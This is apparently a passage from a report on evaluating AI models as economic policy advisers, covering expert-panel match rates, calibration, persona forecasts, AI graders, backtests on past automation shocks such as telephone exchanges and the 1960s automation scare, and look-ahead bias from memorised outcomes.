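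That may be right, but the measure is sensitive to small differences in similarity. The formula gives each answer a weight of exp(*s*/0.01), where *s* is its similarity score. A lead of 0.01 in similarity therefore makes an answer 2.7 times as likely, and a lead of 0.03 makes it 20 times as likely, so chance differences in wording could look like strong conviction. The researchers found that moderate changes to the 0.01 did not affect their main results, but they acknowledge that a model they were testing wrote the reference texts.

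### Beating economists at agreeing with economists

Individual experts matched the modal vote of their own panels 52.4 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better. The experts' rate measures how divided the panels are, because it is the average share of votes that the most common answer receives. If half a panel agrees with a statement, 30 percent are uncertain and 20 percent disagree, half of its members match the modal vote, however skilled they are. The models' higher match rates therefore do not show that they are better economists than the panellists.

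Suppose five economists vote on five questions, splitting three to two each time, and the dissenters rotate so that everyone dissents twice. Each economist then matches the majority 60 percent of the time. A model that has learned the majority view could match it every time and so score higher than any of the five. But if the dissenters turned out to be right on one of the questions, the model would have answered it wrong and still received full marks.

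A match rate above 52.4 percent shows that a model can roughly reproduce professional opinion. This is useful to a government that wants a quick summary of mainstream views, but it isn't evidence that the model can improve on those views.

### Divided panels and new questions

The models matched the panels less often on questions asked after 2019. Their average error rose by 0.007 steps a year on the five-point scale. Once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the experts were, this increase shrank by about three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Recent questions were harder to match mainly because economists disagreed about them more. But these factors together explained only about 9 percent of the variation in error between questions.

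Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions, but part of this failure comes from the scoring. If 20 members of a 50-person panel agree, 19 are uncertain and 11 disagree, "agree" is the right answer by one vote, and a model that answers "uncertain" is marked wrong. Match rates would fall on such questions even if the models' economics were perfect.

Gürdal and Torul also looked for signs that models had memorized the experts' views. A model's training text ends at a cutoff date. If the model relies on articles about past polls, its error should jump on questions asked just after that date. The researchers compared questions from the 18 months before and after the cutoffs of two older models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 steps, equivalent to being off by one more step on about one in five questions. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not jump.

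The Gemini result fits other evidence that models have memorized economic data. A jump that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The Haiku result is weaker evidence of real reasoning than it may seem because, as the researchers point out, the test could have missed a small jump. They chose Gemini and Haiku because there were too few questions from after the newer models' cutoffs. A tester should therefore use polls held after the cutoff of the model being tested and publish those results separately.

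### Confidence

An adviser that is often wrong can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. Gürdal and Torul grouped each model's answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and match rate in each group. They called this the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals the match rate in every group.

| | Average confidence (%) | Matched the modal vote (%) | Calibration error |
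|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 0.101 |
| Grok 4 | 77.4 | 59.0 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8 | 64.6 | 0.206 |
| Human experts | 57.8 | 52.4 | 0.218 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8 | 56.8 | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1 | 45.2 | 0.391 |

All 15 models were more confident than their match rates justified, but 13 had a lower calibration error than the human experts because anyone who confidently dissents is scored as badly calibrated. Experts who reported the highest confidence matched the modal vote less often than those who reported moderate confidence. Some of these highly confident experts may have been overconfident, while others may have had knowledge their colleagues lacked.

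A low calibration error also does not mean that a model's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Grok 4 was too confident overall, but its chance of matching rose by about 12 percentage points with each extra point of confidence out of ten. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was practically the same whether it matched or not. On the third of questions that divided experts most, confidence was a useful signal for Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but almost useless for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who wants to use a model's stated confidence has to test that model on contested questions.

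### Which economists the models resemble

A model can match the modal vote fairly well and still match one school of economists more often than another when the panel splits. Gürdal and Torul compared experts at Chicago and the Hoover Institution, whom they treated as market-oriented, with experts at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, whom they treated as more favourable to government intervention. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match an economist from the market-oriented group, and 1.9 points more likely to match one from the interventionist group, than to match an economist from neither. GPT-5.2 showed no difference between the two groups.

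The paper reports this market-oriented bias in 13 of the 15 models, but that count is based on whether models matched market-oriented economists more often than economists who were neither market-oriented nor interventionist. Ten of the 15 models matched market-oriented economists more often than interventionists. Among the five leading models, that gap was never more than two points, which would change few recommendations.

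The models' reasons lean the other way, toward intervention. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate the market-oriented economist John Cochrane and two more interventionist ones, Daron Acemoglu and Emmanuel Saez. On the 346 questions where the imitations of Cochrane and Acemoglu differed by at least two steps, the reasons of 14 models were closer to those of the imitation Acemoglu. The real economists took no part, so the result depends on how well Claude imitates them. Other researchers have found a pro-intervention lean with a different test. Since the direction of the lean depends on the measure, a tester should use more than one.

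Models agree with each other much more often than experts do. Two models picked the same answer 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for two experts. On the most contested questions, the figures were 61 and 31 percent. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Models matched the experts' most common answer only 58 percent of the time on average, less often than they matched each other, so they must sometimes have departed from it in the same way. A government that consults AI systems from five companies will therefore probably get a narrower range of views than it would from five economists.

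### What the panels think about AI and jobs

Copying expert economists' advice on automation is difficult because many of them are undecided. In May 2026, the Clark Center asked its US panel whether AI would cause "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports that, with votes weighted by each expert's confidence, almost two thirds were uncertain, 9 percent agreed, 23 percent disagreed and 2 percent strongly disagreed. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) presented the same poll to a wider audience in August.

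The panel was more decided on two related questions. Fifty-one percent agreed or strongly agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, while 13 percent disagreed. Sixty-nine percent agreed or strongly agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain.

The most common vote on unemployment was "uncertain", an answer several models hardly ever give. In *Silicon Experts*, Grok 4.1 gave it for 0.7 percent of questions, compared with 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that never answers "uncertain" would fail this question even if its analysis of automation were sound. Answering "uncertain" would pass, but that answer alone would be of little use to a government.

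The panellists' comments, which the Clark Center published with the votes, are more useful than the totals. Erik Hurst of Chicago wrote that past labour-displacing technologies had lowered labour force participation instead of raising unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation more likely. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected unemployment in countries where wages are rigid, and stagnant or falling wages elsewhere. Iván Werning of MIT thought unemployment more likely where displaced workers receive generous benefits. These economists may all expect serious harm to workers without agreeing that *unemployment* will rise substantially, so an adviser would be wrong to read the vote as a sign that little will happen.

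The wording and time frame of a survey also affect the comparison. In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, asked economists about AI's effect on employment over the next year. Fifty-two percent expected at least a mild drag, 35 percent a net gain and 13 percent no effect. These shares add up to 100 percent, with no answers counted as "uncertain", which makes this panel look more decided than the Clark Center's. A model could agree with one panel but not the other without contradicting itself.

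Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of future AI, so describing that AI in more detail would not necessarily produce an expert consensus for AI advisers to copy.

### Scoring against the spread of views

When experts are divided, a better test compares a model with all of their votes. The tester asks the model to predict what share of the panel will choose each answer, and then measures how far the prediction is from the actual shares. A simple measure is the average number of steps that votes would have to move along the five-point scale to turn one distribution into the other:

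*D* = |*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + |*F*₃ − *G*₃| + |*F*₄ − *G*₄|,

where *F*₁ is the share of the panel that chose "strongly disagree", *F*₂ the share that chose "strongly disagree" or "disagree", and so on up the scale, and *G* is the same for the model's prediction. Here are three invented advisers, scored on the Clark Center's unemployment question. Nobody on the panel strongly agreed, and the 66 percent for "uncertain" is what the other answers leave over.

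| | Strongly disagree (%) | Disagree (%) | Uncertain (%) | Agree (%) | Matches modal vote? | Distance *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2 | 23 | 66 | 9 | | |
| Adviser A | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | Yes | 0.08 |
| Adviser B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Yes | 0.36 |
| Adviser C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | No | 1.18 |

Advisers A and B both match the modal vote, but only A predicts that the experts who took a side mostly disagreed. To judge whether 0.08 is good, a tester could split the panel at random into two halves and measure the distance between them. If a model is no further from the panel than the halves are from each other, it describes expert opinion about as well as a poll of this size can.

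The spread still describes only what economists believe, so it is no more accurate than the panel. A tester should ask separately for the model's own probability that unemployment will rise, because a model could correctly predict that most experts will be uncertain and still, with good reason, assign a high probability to a rise.

### Two thousand personas, one forecast

One way to get this spread of opinion from a model might be to have it play many different economists. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Prompting for Policy*. They took a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of invented experts and selected 2,368 that concerned European monetary policy and were neutral in tone. They had GPT-4o play each persona in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, from 2013 to mid-2025. In each round, the model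 received the bank's latest press release and recent data, and forecast euro-area inflation, core inflation, growth and unemployment.

The personas' median forecast was about as accurate as the human forecasters'. For 2013 to 2023, the two had the same average error in seven of 16 comparisons. The personas did better on growth two years ahead, with an average error of 0.6 percentage points against 0.9, but worse on unemployment in the current year, with 0.2 against 0.1. GPT-4o's training data covers most of these years, which may have given the model an advantage. Accuracy held up in 2024 and 2025, which the researchers treat as after the model's cutoff, but those years include only six survey rounds.

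The personas' forecasts hardly differed. The typical standard deviation of their forecasts for the following year's inflation was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human panel. For long-term unemployment, it was 0.02 points, compared with 0.58 for the panel. In most cases, the middle half of the personas' forecasts were identical. Iadisernia and Camassa also ran the model 100 times per round without a persona, and its accuracy was almost unchanged.

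This limits what a government can gain by asking a model many times. If *n* forecasts each have an error variance of *σ*², and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the variance of their average's error is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Averaging many forecasts improves little on a single forecast when they are highly correlated. Averaging 50 forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 cuts the variance by 69 percent, whereas averaging 2,368 forecasts with a correlation of 0.95 cuts it by only 5 percent.

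The personas' agreement is also a poor guide to how uncertain the future is. From 2013 to 2023, both the model's and the human forecasters' predictions of next year's inflation missed by about one percentage point on average. The spread among the human forecasts was only a quarter of that error, and the spread among the personas' forecasts was less than a twentieth.

### Marking written advice

Votes and forecasts are only part of an adviser's work. A council economist writes memos, and a memo can contain an accurate forecast but recommend a policy for bad reasons. To compare written advice, a tester can give economists and AI systems the same scenario, data and word limit, then have other economists judge the memos without knowing who wrote them. The tester should put all the memos in the same format and vary their order. Judges may still recognize AI writing, so it helps to ask them to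 guess who wrote each memo and check whether their scores correlate with their guesses.

In the simplest comparison, markers choose which of two memos, one by an AI and one by an economist, they would rather send to a minister. If they prefer the AI memo in 60 percent of 100 independent comparisons, that is just enough to rule out an even split by the usual statistical standard. Ten comparisons would be far too few. Markers may also prefer a memo because it is well written, so they should first score the diagnosis, the forecast, the causal claim and the value judgment separately. On an automation shock, for example, they could check whether the memo considers labour force participation, gives a probability and a date for its forecast, compares the policy with doing nothing, and states whose goals it serves.

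At least two people should mark each memo, because a mark that depends on the marker says little about the memo. The raw rate of agreement can mislead here. Suppose two markers each pass 80 percent of memos and agree on 74 percent of them. If they passed memos at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19,

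where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The markers' 74 percent is barely better than chance. On a simpler task, agreement can be much higher. When Iadisernia and Camassa had GPT-4o mini sort their personas by criteria such as whether a description concerned the euro area, its kappa with human raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.81.

In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used a marking scheme of this kind for policy recommendations in social care rather than economics. They collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. They then gave the evidence from each report to GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and a small version of Llama 3, which wrote their own recommendations. Five people with experience of government policymaking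 marked each of 240 recommendations by GPT-4o from 1 to 3 on several criteria.

GPT-4o scored between 2.8 and 2.9 for relevance to the evidence when given no worked example, and about 2.5 for agreement with the human recommendation. But the experts judged only about 60 percent of its recommendations to be actionable, meaning that an agency could put them into practice. The experts saw the human version alongside GPT-4o's and knew which was which. They did not mark the human version on the same scale, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better than 60 percent. Agreement among the experts was fairly low.

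Testers should also have an AI agent write its memo several times. The agent chooses what to search for, which data to use and how to analyse them, and a different choice early on can lead to a different recommendation. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of going the same way as before, a second run has about a 60 percent chance of following the same path. An agent that recommends retraining in 12 runs out of 20 and an income transfer in the other 8 has not given firm advice, however persuasive each memo is. Testers who mark only the best memo will also overrate the agent, because a government would normally get a typical one.

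### AI graders

Expert markers are slow and expensive, so testers often use another model to grade the work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a good place to test this practice because its economists already review the quality of its analysis. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave OpenAI models 543 IMF reports on member countries, published between 2016 and 2024. The models rated from 1 to 4 how well each report linked the financial system to the wider economy, assessed risks and turned those risks into policy advice. They also answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each report's contents. IMF economists had completed the same questionnaire.

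On the yes-or-no questions for 2024, the newer models agreed with the economists 76 to 81 percent of the time. Their overall scores matched the economists' exactly on at most 5 percent of reports, but exact matches were hard to get because the scores had decimals. The researchers' main measure was whether both scores fell on the same side of 3, the line between good reports and weaker ones. By this measure, GPT-4o agreed with the economists on 59 percent of the 2024 reports, GPT-4.1 on 71 percent, GPT-5 on 72 percent and o1 on 75 percent. The newer models also had a better prompt, which included examples of the economists' reviews, so not all of the improvement is due to the models.

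The models were too generous and rarely gave low ratings. The published figures for o1 imply that the economists considered about 60 of the 133 reports from 2024 weak, and that o1 identified only about 33 of these. It agreed with the economists on more than 90 percent of the good ones. A grader like this would be of limited use for catching bad analysis before publication. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may give credit for merely mentioning a topic. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes reported that a document covered climate-related financial risks when it had only mentioned the country's exposure to climate change. The economists may also have graded on a curve, while the models saw each report alone.

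The researchers also ran some of the models twice. On a sample of 35 reports, GPT-4.1 gave the same yes-or-no answer 93 percent of the time, but its two ratings fell on the same side of 3 only 83 percent of the time. This inconsistency limits how often its ratings can match those of economists. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise, but the ratings would still be too generous.

An AI grader may also rate its own work more highly than other models' work. Edwards and her colleagues had GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 grade all the generated recommendations by how well they agreed with the human ones, and they report that GPT-4o and Command R+ favoured their own outputs. Their detailed results do not support this very well. When the models had written without a worked example, GPT-4o rated its own recommendations 0.02 points above Command R+'s on the three-point scale, averaged across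 the three sets of reports. But Command R+ also rated GPT-4o's recommendations higher than its own, by 0.04 points. When the models had seen one example, both graders rated Command R+'s recommendations higher, GPT-4o by the larger margin.

A model may rate its own work highly because the work is good, so a test for favouritism has to compare its marks with those of other graders. By that standard, these results show no clear favouritism. Edwards and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models recognize and favour their own writing, so the risk is real even if this study is weak evidence for it. None of the AI graders agreed closely with the human experts. Two automatic measures tended to track the experts' marks better than the grades from Llama 3 and Command R+ did. Both score similarity to the human recommendation: BERTScore compares meaning, and ROUGE-L looks for shared sequences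 of words. BLEU, another measure of shared wording, was the least reliable of all.

Using a grader from a different company is a sensible precaution, but it may not help much with economic advice. In *Silicon Experts*, models from different companies gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, so a second model may well share the mistake it is supposed to catch. A tester can check for this by planting known errors in some of the memos. For example, a memo could cite a small rise in unemployment as evidence that few people have lost work, even though labor force participation has fallen by five percentage points. If economists catch most of these errors and the AI grader misses them, its marks for the other memos deserve little trust.

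## Choosing past shocks and scoring advice on them

Past shocks give a tester evidence that doesn't depend on what economists believe today. A backtest puts the adviser at some past date, with only the facts that people had then, and compares its answers with what happened. This is fairly simple for a forecast. In August 1964, US unemployment was about 5 percent, and by February 1966 it had fallen to 3.8 percent, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). Suppose an adviser sees the data up to the first date and gives a probability *p* that unemployment will be 5 percent or more at the second. The tester can then use the Brier score,

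(*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An adviser who said 80 percent gets 0.64, and one who said 30 percent gets 0.09.

In a backtest of advice, the adviser must also recommend a policy. Congress had cut taxes early in 1964, but an adviser might have preferred a large programme of public jobs. The government didn't try that, so there is no record of how it would have turned out. The tester therefore has to score the diagnosis and the forecast against the record, and the claims about a policy's effects against later studies, where any exist. A separate problem is that a language model's training data usually includes accounts of the outcome.

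A test that uses only famous shocks rewards an adviser who always predicts disaster, because those shocks became famous for the damage they did. A selection rule set in advance would help, such as taking every occupation that employed at least 1 percent of a country's workers and lost half its jobs within 20 years. The test should also include feared shocks that never happened.

### What happened to workers in earlier shocks

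In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next 20 years, machines replaced most local operators in over half of the US network, one city at a time, and callers began to dial numbers themselves. Similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to estimate how automation affected workers in cities of up to 100,000 people.

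After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated, almost at once, about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group that did this work. Yet employment did not fall among later cohorts of young women. They worked instead as typists, secretaries and food service workers, and most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

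Women already working as telephone operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than their peers in cities that had not automated. Operators of any age who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less.

An adviser in 1925 would have been wrong to predict that young women would face lasting joblessness, or that everybody would adjust. The best advice would have concentrated on older operators. It would also have depended on local conditions, because job losses seem to have outweighed new work in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression weakened demand. By 1933 an adviser could have used a government survey of 78 displaced operators, which Feigenbaum and Gross describe. A year after losing their jobs, 51 were working again, many after a spell of unemployment and for lower pay.

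This episode resembles an AI shock in that the machine replaced the worker outright and closed off a common first job. But the automatic telephone exchange affected only one occupation, so the next group of school leavers could still take typing jobs. AI may take over a common first job and the alternatives to it in the same decade.

Industrial robots affected a wider range of jobs. In a 2020 study of American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Robots, like AI, take over tasks people did, and the harm falls unevenly across regions. But robots spread slowly and mostly in factories, whereas a firm can install software in thousands of offices at once. These national estimates also depend on assumptions about how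 much other regions gained from cheaper goods, because comparing places shows only how much worse one did than another.

The rise of Chinese imports had a different cause but did more damage. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimate that it led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. It resembles an AI shock in its speed and in how badly the usual remedies worked. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) point out in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that the harm to workers was greater than many economists had once thought. An adviser who matched the expert consensus of 2000 would therefore have done poorly on this episode. But tariffs could have kept some of the work in the country, whereas they would not protect workers from a machine installed in their own town. Automation also raises output per hour at home, which leaves more domestic income to tax and share out.

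### The automation scare of the 1960s

In the 1960s, human advisers faced much the same question that governments now put to AI. Late in March 1964, a group of writers, academics and trade unionists released a statement called "The Triple Revolution" in Washington. W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared it, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories expected "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, to make output almost unlimited while unemployment kept rising. They called for public works, cheap housing and some restraint on new technology. They also wanted society to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, as a critic recounted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*.

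The economist Ben Seligman, one of the signatories, used recent data to make the case in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. He argued that output had grown by as much as 6 percent a year, yet no jobs had appeared for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

That August, Congress created a commission to study the matter. Its 14 members included union leaders, company executives and the economist Robert Solow. They published their findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. The commission thought machines determined *which* people lost their jobs, but that total spending determined how many were out of work. Its reasoning comes down to simple arithmetic:

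Δ*u* ≈ *p* + *n* − *h* − *g*,

where Δ*u* is the yearly change in the unemployment rate, *p* is growth in output per hour, *n* is growth in the labour force, *h* is the rate at which working hours shrink and *g* is growth in output. Output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. That fits the record, because unemployment went from about 3 percent to 5.6 percent in roughly seven years.

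The formula holds whatever the cause, so it can't show whether machines or weak spending caused the unemployment. The years after the tax cut are better evidence. Productivity kept rising, but unemployment fell, especially among the people Seligman had thought growth couldn't help. In 1965 the rate for workers with eight years of schooling or less dropped from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while the rate for college graduates went from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. Spending on the Vietnam War accounts for part of the boom, which makes it harder to credit the tax cut. But war spending also adds to demand, so its role in the boom supports the commission's diagnosis.

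The commission also made a conditional forecast: if unemployment was 3 percent in 1975, 88.7 million people would have jobs. In the event, the country was coming out of a deep recession, unemployment averaged 8.5 percent, and about 85.8 million people had jobs. A simple comparison gives an error of about 3 percent, but the condition had failed. At 3 percent unemployment, that year's labour force of 93.8 million would have included 91 million people with jobs, so the commission had, if anything, expected too few. (The official definition of the labour force changed slightly in between.)

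The two groups' recommendations overlapped more than their diagnoses did. The commission wanted the government to keep demand growing, act as employer of last resort, offer 14 years of free education and put a floor under family income. The memorandum's signatories also wanted to guarantee incomes, but they did so because they thought work was disappearing, while the commission wanted to protect families who could not provide for themselves even when jobs were plentiful. Congress never enacted a general income floor, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

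The commission did much better on the diagnosis and the ten-year outlook, but its advice on demand had a drawback. A December 1966 review in The New York Review of Books criticized it for not asking how to stop government deficits from pushing up wages and prices. The commission had seen that inflation was becoming a danger, but its main answer was more training. Inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1965 to over 5 percent in 1969.

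### Where a policy's effect is known

A tester can score a claim about a policy if the government gave the policy to some people but not to others who were otherwise alike. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, did this by accident. Its standard package is retraining with extended unemployment benefits. Only workers aged 50 or over can choose wage insurance instead. If their new job pays less than the old one, the government pays up to half the difference for as long as two years.

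A worker who loses a job at 50 is hardly different from one who loses it at 49, so a jump in outcomes at 50 probably comes from rules that change at that age. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which may draw people out of work. Hyman, Kovak and Leive therefore subtracted the jump among workers who had applied for trade assistance and been denied. They used records on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

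They found that access to wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, an effect that faded to zero after four years. Access raised earnings over those four years by more than $18,000, compared with average earnings of $68,630 for workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. The policy also paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid out less in unemployment benefits.

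Comparing with denied workers makes the estimated benefit larger, so its size depends on whether those workers are a fair comparison. The researchers found that the two groups had similar characteristics. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia alone, suggested that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects.

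To turn this into a test, one can describe the programme and ask the adviser for an 80 percent range for the effect on employment two years after job loss. The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = width + 10 × distance by which the range misses the result.

The 10 comes from 2 / (1 − 0.8). Lower scores are again better. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimates 8.8 points for that date, without the adjustment for denied workers. An adviser who answered 5 to 15 points would score 10, and one who answered 0 to 6 would score 6 + 10 × 2.8 = 34. Small differences in score mean little because the estimate is uncertain.

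Retraining is harder to assess, but researchers can use the fact that some officials judge applications more strictly than others. If cases are assigned to officials at random, similar workers can get different decisions. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor be Retrained?* uses these differences in strictness to study 20 years of the programme.

These results don't establish that wage insurance would work in a large automation shock. The people studied were about 50 years old and made up a small part of the workforce. Hyman and his colleagues warn that the figures could change if the insurance covered a much larger share of displaced workers. Encouragingly, they found similar results in areas of high and low unemployment. But wage insurance pays only those who find a job, so it is of little use if AI takes the lower-paid jobs as well. An adviser who cites the $18,000 without mentioning this should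 score well on facts but poorly on advice.

### Judging advice by what people knew

When no study has measured a policy's effects, a tester can still ask whether the advice was reasonable given the evidence at the time. In *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic*, OECD economists Koelle, Kwak and Brunnengräber (2026) did this for advice from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. They went through four editions of its *Economic Outlook*, from June 2020 to December 2021, and noted whether the OECD had advised each country to loosen policy, tighten it or leave it unchanged. They then compared the advice with the data available when it was given.

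In May 2021, the OECD advised 17 of 21 monetary authorities to leave policy unchanged. By December, inflation in the median member country had reached 5.4 percent. The advice looks poor in hindsight, but the official figures available in May put output in the average country in early 2021 at 3 percent below its pre-pandemic level. Later revisions cut that gap to less than 1 percent. The OECD had overestimated spare capacity in 33 of the 38 countries. Unemployment was not a reliable guide to spare capacity either, because job-support schemes had disrupted its usual relationship with output.

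Koelle and colleagues conclude that better data would not have changed the direction of the advice in 2020, but might have led the OECD to reconsider low interest rates earlier in 2021. They want future advice to state its assumptions and risks more explicitly. This seems fair, though the reviewers were OECD staff, for whom "nobody could have known" is a convenient defence. Czechia, Hungary and Poland did raise interest rates in 2021, but inflation was higher in their region than elsewhere, so their decisions don't prove that others should have followed. The review also leaves open how far forecasters could have reduced their errors with the data they had.

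The method also works for AI advisers, and with them it is easier to tell whether bad data caused a mistake. A tester can't find out what the OECD's economists would have advised in May 2021 with corrected statistics, but can run a model twice, once with the original figures and once with the revised ones. If the model recommends low interest rates only in the first run, the original figures caused the mistake. If it recommends them in both, the cause is probably its reasoning or its priorities. The tester should also give the model credit for stating in advance what would change its advice, such as a given rate of inflation.

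### How much ten episodes can show

Few past shocks are large enough and well enough documented to use. Suppose a tester finds ten independent ones and marks each main call right or wrong. An adviser who tosses a coin will get seven or more right with probability

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percent. The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get exactly seven, eight, nine and ten right. To bring the chance below 5 percent, the tester would have to demand nine out of ten. But an adviser who really is right 70 percent of the time would reach nine only about 15 percent of the time, so the test would fail most good advisers.

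Testing several models makes a lucky pass more likely. If five advisers guess independently by coin flip, the chance that at least one gets seven or more of the ten episodes right is 61 percent. Coin flipping may also be too weak a baseline, because an adviser who always predicted recovery would get eight right if employment recovered in eight of the episodes.

Splitting an episode into many cases adds little independent evidence. The pandemic hit all 38 OECD countries, but they shared the virus and the shipping delays, and 17 of them shared a central bank. As with the forecasts of GPT-4o's personas, correlated errors limit the gain from adding more cases. With an average correlation of 0.5, the 38 countries count as roughly two independent ones. The 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched to dial telephones by 1940 are excellent for estimating what happened to operators, but they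 all faced the same machine, so testing an adviser on them doesn't show how it would handle a different one.

### Whether AI has a precedent

Many people would reject testing on past shocks because they think AI is unlike anything before it. People said the same of the machines of 1964, which Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, called "something completely new". Within two years unemployment was below 4 percent. But that false alarm doesn't show that concern about AI is mistaken, and the 1966 commission had looked only ten years ahead.

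The reviewer in The New York Review of Books put the objection well with a story about horses. The number of horses in America rose until 1910, when there were about 20 million, and their working hours were getting shorter. A commission on the future of horses in 1907 would have looked at this record and forecast that both trends would continue. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The reviewer concluded that the real issue was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines. Karger and colleagues found that economists today cite historical base rates as one reason for expecting growth close to its past trend, so the objection also applies to those economists and to any model that has learned from their work.

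The reply is that the same mechanisms recur even if no past shock matches AI. Machines displace the people who do a task, those with the most experience in it often lose most, and firms find new uses for the workers who become available. The women who would have been operators could learn to type, whereas horses had little to offer except muscle. The disagreement is about whether people will still have other work to move to. If AI can do most new tasks as cheaply as people can, the first two mechanisms will still operate but the third will fail. No backtest can settle that, because in every episode here people could still do plenty of work that the machines could not.

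A tester can check whether an adviser understands this by changing a past episode. Suppose that in the 1920s machines had taken over typing and food service as well as the switchboards. School leavers would have had far fewer jobs open to them, and helping only the older operators would no longer have been enough. There is no historical record to score the answer against, but an adviser that gives the same advice for both versions has probably memorized the outcome without learning what caused it.

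## Removing hindsight from backtests

A language model's training text usually covers what happened after the date a backtest simulates. If a tester asks a model to advise the US government as of August 1964, that text almost certainly includes the boom that followed, the inflation after it and decades of argument about both. Look-ahead bias is the undeserved increase in the model's score that results from this hindsight.

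Removing hindsight from a statistical forecast is simple. Economists estimate their equations on data up to some date, make a forecast, then move the date forward and repeat. But a company trains a large language model once, on text from every period, and training a new one for each date in a backtest would be very expensive.

### Figures, endings and verdicts

A model can memorize figures, such as the unemployment rate in February 1966, or just how an episode ended, for instance that inflation took off after the pandemic. When testing advice, the most troublesome memory is of economists' later verdict on a policy. In May 2021, the OECD advised most central banks to leave policy unchanged, and many economists have since argued that interest rates should have risen sooner. A model trained on those arguments may recommend higher rates when a tester asks it for advice as of May 2021, and it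 can support the advice with figures from the prompt. Its judgment would then seem better than that of the OECD's economists only because its training data included later criticism of them.

A model's memory of which policies worked is also the hardest to keep out of a backtest. A tester can leave out figures and disguise the country, but has to list wage insurance as an option if the adviser is to choose it, and a model trained on the American studies will associate it with success. A government facing the next shock would want its adviser to draw on those studies, but they prevent the backtest from showing whether the adviser could have found the right answer before the research was done. The adviser would need that ability in an automation shock without close precedents, because there would be no such research to draw on.

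### Telling a model to ignore the future

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models still recalled economic and financial figures accurately when the prompt forbade them to use anything they knew from after a given date. Masking names and dates also failed, because the models could reconstruct them from the remaining text. They also point out that once a model has seen the outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. A failed attempt to extract a figure doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored it.

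*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) cites earlier research showing that these instructions are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is related to the question only by cause and effect. Such cases are common in policy advice. For example, the best answer to a question about interest rates in 2021 depends on the inflation of 2022, even though the question doesn't mention it.

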